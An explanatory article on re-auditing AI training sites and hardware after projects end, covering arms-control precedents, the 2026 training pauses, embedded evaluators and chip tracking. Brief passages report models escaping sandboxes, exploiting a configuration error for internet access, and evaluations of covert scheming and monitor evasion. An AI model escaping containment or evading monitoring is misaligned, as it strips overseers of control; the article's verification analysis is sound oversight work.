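# Re-inspecting AI training sites and computing hardware after a project has ended

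## What an ended AI project is, and what it leaves behind

A re-audit is a check of the site, hardware or records of an AI training run or research programme that the operator describes as completed, cancelled or paused. The idea comes from arms control, where nuclear and chemical weapons treaties let inspectors return to former production sites. Re-audits matter for AI because ending a project destroys very little. The chips still work, the building keeps its power supply, somebody holds the trained model, and the people who made it know how to make another.

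Any agreement to limit the most capable AI systems needs a way to tell whether work that was supposed to stop has stopped. The verifier, the body that checks this, could be another state, an international agency, a regulator or an independent auditor. Some writers want verifiers to keep returning to former sites, some would track the chips wherever they go, and others doubt that repeated visits are worthwhile. Most of the literature deals with current or future training, so much of what can be said about ended projects is inferred from it.

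### What a training run needs

The model behind a system such as ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. Computers pass data through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash without starting over. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further. Copies are easy to move because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

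The first stage of training, pre-training, gives the model its basic abilities from a large body of data, and it is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can halt one stage and continue the other, so a claim to have paused training is unclear unless the company specifies the stage.

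Compute is the amount of calculation a project uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The work runs on AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to share one task. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at its Memphis site in 2025. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 140 megawatts at full load, not counting servers, networking and cooling. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, three months of training on the whole cluster uses roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of that size is expensive to leave idle, so its owner has good reason to give it new work as soon as a training run ends.

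### Four kinds of ending

When a run is complete, the operator has the model it wanted. A verifier would want to know how much compute went into the model, whether its abilities match the operator's description, and who holds copies of the weights and what they are doing with them. Completing a run may not end the model's development, because a finished model can be trained further.

A cancelled training run may still leave behind a capable model, since training improves a model gradually and a late checkpoint can be close to the finished product. The important facts are the date of the last checkpoint and whether anyone has continued training from it, perhaps under another project's name.

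An operator that pauses a project intends to resume it and keeps everything in place to do so. The verifier needs to know exactly which runs and stages of training the pause covers, whether the chips are idle or have moved to other jobs, and what has to happen before work resumes. The restart time, which is how long the project would need to resume the halted activity, is shortest after a pause.

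A converted site now does other work, such as serving an existing model to customers or running scientific simulations. This work would also keep the chips busy and the electricity bill high, so a verifier couldn't tell from either whether training had started again. The verifier would have to find out whether the new workload is the one the operator describes. If the chips have left the building, the verifier would also want to know where they went.

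| What remains | Completed run | Cancelled run | Paused run | Converted site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | On site, free for the next job | On site, free for other jobs | On site, idle or on smaller jobs | On site with a new workload, or sold and moved |
| Building and power | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Weights | Final model and checkpoints | Checkpoints up to the stop | Latest checkpoint, ready to continue | Possibly elsewhere, in any number of copies |
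| Records | Whole, if the operator kept them | Break off at the stop | In use, since a restart depends on them | Easily lost when systems change hands |
| Staff | Go on to the next model | Join other teams or leave | On call | Mostly gone from the site |

### Two questions for a re-audit

A re-audit can check whether the operator described the past work accurately. The evidence is in the weights, the staff's memories and above all the training transcript, a record of data, code, settings and checkpoints complete enough for someone to repeat parts of the run. This evidence gets worse as operators overwrite logs and engineers take other jobs, which is an argument for checking early and thoroughly. Because the facts about past work don't change, nobody has to repeat a check that was good enough.

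Inspectors can also use a re-audit to check whether prohibited work has resumed. They can look at what the chips are running, how much power the site draws and whether new checkpoints have appeared. Their findings hold only for the day of the visit, because an idle cluster can start training again within days. The case for re-inspection has to rest on detecting resumed work, but this is also what inspecting a single site reveals least about, because the operator can copy the weights to an undeclared cluster.

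Whether an operator has described a past training run accurately and whether it has stopped training are separate questions. An operator can give an exact account of an old run while continuing it in a building that no inspector knows about, or it can lie about how it trained a model and never train again.

Any judgment about resumption also requires a rule to measure against. The companies that paused in 2026 set their own terms for the pause and were free to start again when they judged those terms met.

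### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's September account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August.

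The next pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI spent the time tightening its security and, as a test, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. It resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The restart itself presumably took less than 11 days, since that period included repairs and tests. The company announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so anyone who relied on the announcement learned of it 22 days late.

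METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on company devices that never left the building. The review ended more than a month before the September pause began, and OpenAI did not sign its next agreements with outside assessors until 16 November. The dates of the pause therefore come only from OpenAI's own account. In October, METR and Redwood also said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had found in the summer.

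Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed a training run rather than interrupting one. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company moved the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News, in *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, says the company wants to protect the weights better and improve alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress by January. It has also postponed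 some product launches and the full internal deployment of one advanced model, according to UA.News.

A postponed start is harder to verify than a pause. It leaves no last checkpoint that inspectors could date, and it need not cause a drop in activity, because the chips can stay busy with the smaller research. An earlier plan with an earlier start date would prove the delay, but that plan belongs to Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see the day pre-training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough.

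The objection is strong but slightly overstated. The same commentator reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would expose the company to legal penalties, so the commentator accepts that something in the schedule really did change. Investors still cannot see the schedule, but they could sue over a lie about it. METR has also had six people inside Anthropic since October. They could confirm the delay if their access extends to training plans, and no other outside body has an obvious way to do so.

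Anthropic also has a voluntary rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work may go ahead. Its chief executive wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, which would create a legal prohibition that starts when a training run ends. Inspectors could not judge compliance from machine activity, because the chips could lawfully run at full load throughout. They would have to judge what people were using the model for. Tech Trenches points out that, under the voluntary rule, Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research.

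### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He argues that no government lawyer would leave "believe" and "should" in such an agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies commit to meeting regularly about standards and best practices.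 An auditor who wanted to return to a site after a project had ended could not rely on the accord.

The companies' separate pledges go further in practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

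By mid-October, the six METR staff at Anthropic had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers carry out narrowly defined investigations and need approval to publish. Another evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group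 of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems when an evaluation calls for them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that need-based access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to attest.

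Apollo's task is to test four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers during training, evaluation and internal use, and whether monitors would detect it. None of the claims is about whether a training run has stopped. Dated checkpoints could in principle show whether training advanced between 20 September and 1 October. The assessors may therefore have access to the material needed to re-audit that pause, but nobody has given them that job. A pause of more than four months would also outlast Apollo's stay.

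All of these evaluators are private bodies that the companies chose and admitted. The Accord is not binding, so it gives foreign inspectors no right of entry, and the evaluator agreements apply only to the parties that made them. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but each side would choose what to report. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written on 1 December for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) urges the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. A right of foreign inspection would most likely come from that deal, which he describes as something governments have yet to negotiate.

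## The case for returning to former sites

If Washington and Beijing negotiated a right of inspection, they would have to decide whether it ends when a project does. Arms control negotiators have faced the same decision over missile bases, chemical plants and nuclear facilities, and several times they let inspectors keep returning after a site had closed. Their reasons apply fairly well to AI, but their methods are harder to apply because a data centre that has stopped training can do a lot of other lawful work.

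### Why go back to a closed site

The easiest place for an operator to resume a banned training run would be the original site, which already has a grid connection, cooling, a fast network between the chips and engineers who know how the cluster behaves. To resume it secretly elsewhere, the operator would have to acquire another large stock of chips or move the old ones, then find enough power to run them. Repeated visits to the old site take away the easiest way to cheat and leave slower, more conspicuous ones.

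The case for returning to former sites gets stronger as training runs grow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP if past trends continued. It would need 5 gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of chips equivalent to the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip often used as a unit of computing power. Few places could host such a run, and inspectors would probably know most of them already. A violator could do without the old site if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread one run over many locations, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their force in either case.

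A closing inspection covers only one day, and the operator usually knows the date in advance. It does give inspectors a baseline, such as a count of the chips, a plan of the building and the power the site draws when idle, but these records are of little use if inspectors have no right to return.

The right to return can deter a restart even if inspectors seldom use it. An operator considering a restart must expect that inspectors could visit on any day of a run that may last months. Even a low risk of discovery can deter the operator if the penalty is severe. Belfield suggests that governments let only compliant developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, so a company caught restarting could lose the hardware for its next model.

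Routine visits also avoid the need for an accusation. Many treaties allow a challenge inspection, in which one country demands a visit because it suspects another of cheating. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, observes that countries tend not to use this right when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. If the treaty grants a fixed number of visits each year, inspectors can go to a former site without any country having to allege a violation there.

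### Emptied missile bases

The fullest set of rules for former sites is in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty also covered missile bases, which counted as eliminated only after their owner had removed the missiles, launchers and equipment, destroyed the supporting structures and stopped all related activity there.

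The owner had to announce a base's closing date at least 30 days ahead, and this notice triggered a closing inspection. The other side had 60 days from the scheduled date to inspect, and if it didn't, the base counted as eliminated anyway. Each base could have only one closing inspection, and none if the other side had already inspected it after its closing date, during the first count of all missiles.

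If the rules had ended there, each side would have had to trust that the other's closed bases stayed closed. The treaty therefore added a yearly allowance of inspections for 13 years, which each side could use at former bases and support facilities without giving a reason. The allowance was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Both countries had to destroy their last missiles within three years, so about two thirds of the allowance (125 inspections) fell in a period when, on the treaty's timetable, only former sites remained to visit. Those inspections served to check that nothing had come back. The summary by International Information Programs describes the inspections as short-notice and dates the end of the whole regime to 31 May 2001.

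The right also extended to allied countries that had hosted the missiles, although neither side could use more than half its yearly inspections in any one of them. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, since a company can train its models in a data centre abroad.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles covered by the INF Treaty as planned. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems. The Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and the cover of Harahan (2019), *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency, shows the two team chiefs signing a joint report that month.

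The most serious early dispute over hidden missiles under the INF Treaty concerned bases that the treaty did not list, rather than closed ones. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles at such bases. The treaty banned these missiles, and Moscow had supplied them without ever declaring them. The yearly allowance of inspections covered only listed sites, so it could not be used at these bases. Neither side announced finding a banned missile at a base the other had closed. That record is equally consistent with inspections having deterred cheating and with neither side having wanted to reopen an old base after its missiles were scrapped.

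The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of weapon. The two START treaties only limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons, so a missile that was prohibited at a closed base could be legal at another base. AI is closer to the START case, because most computing would remain legal under any likely agreement.

Under the first START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, once one side gave notice that it had eliminated a facility, the other could visit it under a category called formerly declared facility inspections. Each side could make up to three of these visits a year and needed no evidence of wrongdoing. New START, which took effect in 2011, kept this right but put former sites in the same category as places that held non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities. Each side had eight visits a year for the whole category, so visiting a former site left one fewer for sites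 still in use.

Under both treaties, inspectors visited former facilities to confirm that they were not being used for "purposes inconsistent with this Treaty". An inspector with that mandate can look for any forbidden use of the building, including one unrelated to its former role. The two governments kept their inspection reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what inspectors found at former sites. The right to inspect also proved fragile. The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020, and they had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

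### Plants that went on working

A data centre that has been put to a new use is more like a converted chemical weapons plant than an empty missile base. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets members convert a former weapons plant to peaceful production instead of demolishing it, if the other members approve. The converting country must destroy the specialised equipment, and the finished plant must be no more capable of being turned into a weapons plant than an ordinary civilian plant.

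Inspectors can then return for ten years, starting when the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, certifies that the conversion is complete. During that period the country must give them unimpeded access to the plant at any time, with no yearly limit on visits. After that, the organisation's governing council decides what further checks to make. Member states declared 97 production facilities, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23. The OPCW has not announced that any of the 23 went back to making weapons.

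The convention first made a restart difficult and only then relied on visits to catch one, and that order matters for AI. Its standard for conversion, that a converted plant be no more capable of making weapons than an ordinary chemical plant, works only because an ordinary plant cannot readily make nerve agent. An operator that moves a cluster from training to serving customers would meet the same standard without altering the data centre, which would be no more capable of training a banned model than any other with the same chips.

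Nuclear inspection rules distinguish between closed-down and decommissioned facilities, although the word "closed" can describe both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that countries can adopt on top of their basic inspection arrangements, defines a closed-down facility as one where operations have stopped and the nuclear material is gone. A facility is decommissioned only once its owner has also removed or disabled the equipment essential to its use.

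A closed-down facility stays under ordinary inspection. For a decommissioned one, the protocol gives the IAEA the access it needs to confirm the facility's status, usually at 24 hours' notice. There is no yearly quota of visits, but the agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to be selective. It publishes its conclusions country by country, so there is no public count of what inspectors found at decommissioned sites.

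Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, counts definitions and mechanics among the tiresome but critical parts of verification. The definitions of closed-down and decommissioned facilities would settle much of how to treat former AI sites. A site whose training run has finished, stopped early or paused, or that has been converted to serving customers, resembles a closed-down facility because its essential equipment is still there and still works. Only a site whose chips are gone or no longer function resembles a decommissioned facility. An AI agreement that used this distinction would keep nearly every ended project under full inspection and reserve lighter checks for sites without working chips.

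### The Syrian laboratories

Syria provides the best evidence that a later visit can find what earlier ones did not. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah, two sites of the government institute behind the country's chemical weapons programme. It acted after investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that government forces were still using chemical weapons, three years after Syria joined the convention and promised to destroy its stocks. Inspectors were to visit each site and take samples twice a year, with no end date.

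In the first two rounds, in 2017, the inspectors saw nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. Inspections continued after American missiles struck Barzah in April 2018. In the third round, in November 2018, a sample from Barzah contained a chemical on the second of the convention's three control lists. The OPCW found Syria's explanation inadequate and kept the question open for years. If inspections had stopped after the first two rounds, nobody would have taken that sample.

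The case is a limited precedent for ended AI projects. Both laboratories had a suspect history, but they were still operating. The discovery also depended on chemicals, which can leave residue on floors and in drains long after work stops. A training run leaves its traces in files and logs, which the operator can delete before inspectors arrive. A third visit to a data centre could still catch a run in progress, but it would be much less likely to find one that had ended the month before.

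### What the AI proposals provide

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the fifteen-article draft as one example of what governments might sign.

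Under this plan, a building comes under inspection because of the chips inside it. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The rule makes no exception for finished projects, so a former training site would stay under inspection for as long as it held more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether the operator called its project completed, cancelled or paused. The rule would stop applying there if the operator emptied the building, but inspectors might still get in, because the plan lists challenge inspections among the ways to find undeclared chips.

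The choice of 16 chips makes sense given how long so few would take to reach the limits on training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as the earlier estimate for xAI's Memphis cluster assumed, a group of 16 needs about 18 days to reach the level at which monitoring starts and about five years to reach the banned level. A former site the size of the whole Memphis cluster could reach the banned level in three and a half hours, which explains why Scher and colleagues ask for continuous access, while the missile treaties allowed only a few visits a year.

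An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development*, treated inspections as one method among several. MIRI's *Summary* of the report suggests visits under an arrangement like START, in which inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. It does not discuss runs that have ended. It does recommend that data centres log what their chips do for later audit, and these logs would help a re-audit if operators had to keep them after a project closed. It also advises governments to prioritise tracking chips over tracking data centres, which would make former sites a secondary concern.

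Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not mention ended projects either. In a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, they found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly. Their plan for AI therefore puts continuous monitoring of data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing first and on-site inspections second. An anomaly in the data or a request from a member state could trigger an inspection, and the largest facilities would also get routine visits. A sufficiently unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation.

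Whether this plan would reach a former training site depends on what puts a facility in the top tier, which the proposal leaves open. If the criterion were the number of chips, the site would keep getting routine visits after its project ended. If it were the current workload, routine visits would stop as soon as the operator announced that training was over. Inspectors could then return only in response to an anomaly or a request, and a restart disguised as ordinary customer traffic might not lead to either.

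Joint work by American and Chinese experts offers less on former sites than some of its publicity suggests. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, published proposals to address military accidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described them as safeguards modelled on nuclear arms control. The proposals it reports include limits on AI near nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents, but not inspection of data centres, whether working or closed. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

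*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers and published on 24 November, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check. "This run stopped on 20 September and has not resumed" would be such a claim. The paper groups verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues present it as a basis for dialogue and say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

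None of these proposals is as specific as the INF Treaty's allowance for inspecting former bases. Such a right might be left to separate agreements on the details of inspections. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left those details for each country to settle with the IAEA. The INF negotiators wrote the yearly number of inspections into the treaty itself, so neither side could later claim that the right to return was an administrative matter.

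### A building with many lawful uses

The missile and chemical treaties covered items with a narrow purpose. An SS-20 missile at a former base was a violation whatever its owner said. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with AI chips, since the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector who finds chips running at a former training site therefore learns very little from that alone.

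How much this weakens the analogy depends on what the agreement forbids. If it limits the amount of computing in a training run, inspectors again have something to count, much as they did under the missile treaties. They need to establish only whether the site is training a model and on what scale, not what the model is for. A ban on a type of research gives them no such measure, since a small experiment on a dangerous technique may look like any other small job. Scher and colleagues would impose both kinds of rule, and for the ban on research they rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as inspection. Return visits to a site are much better suited to checking limits on computing than bans on research.

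The INF negotiators faced a similar problem at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The treaty banned the SS-20 but let the factory go on assembling a long-range missile, one stage of which looked like an SS-20 stage from the outside. Occasional inspections could not have shown which of the two missiles left the plant between visits. The treaty excluded former missile factories from the yearly inspections and gave each side the right to watch the gates of one plant continuously. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

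The treaty also tied monitoring to the activity that made it necessary. If, after the second year, neither country assembled a missile that could be confused with a banned one for 12 months in a row, both lost the right to monitor the other's plant until assembly started again. A similar rule for AI could require continuous monitoring while a former training site holds enough chips to break the limit, and occasional visits once it does not. A missile is too big to leave a factory unnoticed, but a guard at the gate would not see a finished model leave a data centre through a cable, so AI inspectors would need access to the chips and the network.

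The older precedents apply almost unchanged to an emptied building. Thousands of AI chips and their cooling and power equipment are about as easy to notice in a bare hall as a missile launcher, so short visits at irregular intervals can confirm that nobody has brought them back. An emptied site is also the least worrying kind, because a restart would require new hardware.

Where the chips remain, an inspectorate with a right to return needs inspectors who can interpret what they see, and needs them for a long time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a frontier AI company. They also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on staff service for a loss of expertise. If an AI inspectorate copied both that limit and the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten years of access to converted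 plants, nobody who inspected a site when it closed would still be on the staff for the final visit.

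## The case for tracking chips instead of sites

A right to return to a former training site is much less useful once the chips have left. The operator can move them to another building, sell them, or rent them over the internet to a customer abroad, and the old site will still pass every inspection. Several groups of researchers therefore propose that verifiers track the chips themselves, from the factory to the scrapyard, and check what they run. An ended project would then need no separate inspection system, because its chips would still be monitored whatever the operator said about the project.

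### Why the chips matter more than the building

An operator can easily move the weights and the engineers to another city, but cannot do large-scale training there without thousands of chips. A verifier who knew where nearly all AI chips were could notice the new cluster without finding the copied weights.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is a practical thing to focus on because it can be measured and only a few companies have much of it. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. He thinks an operator would find it very hard to do that while pretending to use all its chips for something else.

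Chips also move in ways that site inspections cannot track. The opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. This figure is a rough guide at best, but at $40,000 a chip it would mean 250,000 chips, more than xAI had in Memphis in 2025. Foreign customers can also rent a cluster and use it without any hardware crossing a border. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access in November 2026.

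The argument is weaker when a project ended because it succeeded. Running a finished model (inference) takes far fewer chips than training one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, would let people keep running today's models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If a developer had already made a model that was, governments would also have to monitor inference and bring even small clusters capable of running it into monitored data centres. Tracking only large clusters could stop a project from resuming, but people could still use the model it had produced.

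### Knowing where the chips are

A registry would start at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and reports it to the verifier with the name of the first buyer. The buyer reports which data centre houses the chip, and each later owner reports any move or resale. When a chip wears out, its last owner has to prove that it no longer works, because otherwise owners could easily hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped. The verifier compares the number of chips made with the number owners report, and inspectors count the chips at some sites to check the reports.

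Site inspectors can establish that a training hall is empty, but without a chip registry they cannot trace the chips that used to be there. With a registry, the operator that emptied the hall would have to report where every chip went, and the new owners would have to confirm it.

Location checks test whether a chip is roughly where its owner says. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is less than 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Beijing. The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away.

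A chip's replies to several servers narrow down its location. The median error can be under 100 kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. A chip moved from a declared data centre to an undeclared one across town would still pass the location check.

American lawmakers want location checks mainly to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026 with overwhelming support, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version, according to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq. The measure is not yet law because Congress still has to settle the final text of the defence bill. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall between striking deals with China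 and strictly enforcing controls on chips and compute.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that defends the bill, says the checks would reveal a chip's approximate region but not its model, data or computations. That may ease some fears of surveillance, but it also makes the act less useful for re-audits. American officials might learn that a chip from an ended project had turned up in a country where it wasn't allowed, but not that it had started training again in a permitted country. Because the act is a rule for exports, it also would not cover chips that never left the United States.

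Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that checks a chip's location, starting with its Blackwell chips. An owner with something to hide can decline to install it, so a verifier would need a legal requirement like the one in the bill.

### Knowing what the chips are running

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that an operator has described its declared work accurately and that this work is within the rules. The verifier also has to confirm that the operator is doing no undeclared work, on known or hidden chips. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence and argue that any one of them, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. They cover large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips in use for several months.

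| Layer | Source of evidence | Assessment by Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run | Some versions are common, but serious technical and security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips | Some versions would fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals | Would fit existing chips, but probably need separate trusted clusters for analysis |
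| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Possible without the other side's help, but harder for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. That is a problem for chip tracking, which depends mainly on those layers. A registry would help rule out hidden chips, though it is not one of the layers.

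Security features let a chip produce evidence about itself, a process called attestation. When the chip starts, secure boot allows it to load only software with a valid signature. The chip then computes a hash of that software, a short code that changes if the software changes, and signs the hash with its secret key. The verifier compares the hash with a list of approved hashes.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support a version of attestation as part of Confidential Computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the data centre's owner while the chip is working on it. But a verifier needs protection against an owner who has physical possession of the chip and may have a government's help.

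A valid hash also reveals little about purpose, since one training program can produce many kinds of model. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to reliably identify what code does when its author has tried to disguise it, and how to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design.

Chips could also attest to how they are connected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats fast links between chips as a key requirement for training advanced models, so a record of which chips shared a network would help check claims about a training run. If an operator broke up a cluster after ending a project, such a record could also reveal that someone had reassembled it.

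A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, and the verifier can compare that traffic with the work the operator has declared. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would add 0.2% to 1.5% to its total cost, or $20 million to $150 million for a site that cost $10 billion. The internal traffic is so fast that the verifier would probably have to sample it randomly instead of recording all of it.

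Taps can also preserve evidence for an audit after a project has ended. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put a tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to compute hashes of everything that passes through. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, the verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier can choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator puts that data into a secure facility, which checks it and releases an answer in an agreed format.

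This method suits ended projects well because an auditor could ask new questions after the run and even have parts of the computation repeated. It works only if somebody installed the taps before the run began and the operator has kept the data since. An agreement would have to treat missing data as a violation, or an operator could avoid questions by deleting its files. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover undeclared chips, so the taps would need to be combined with a chip registry.

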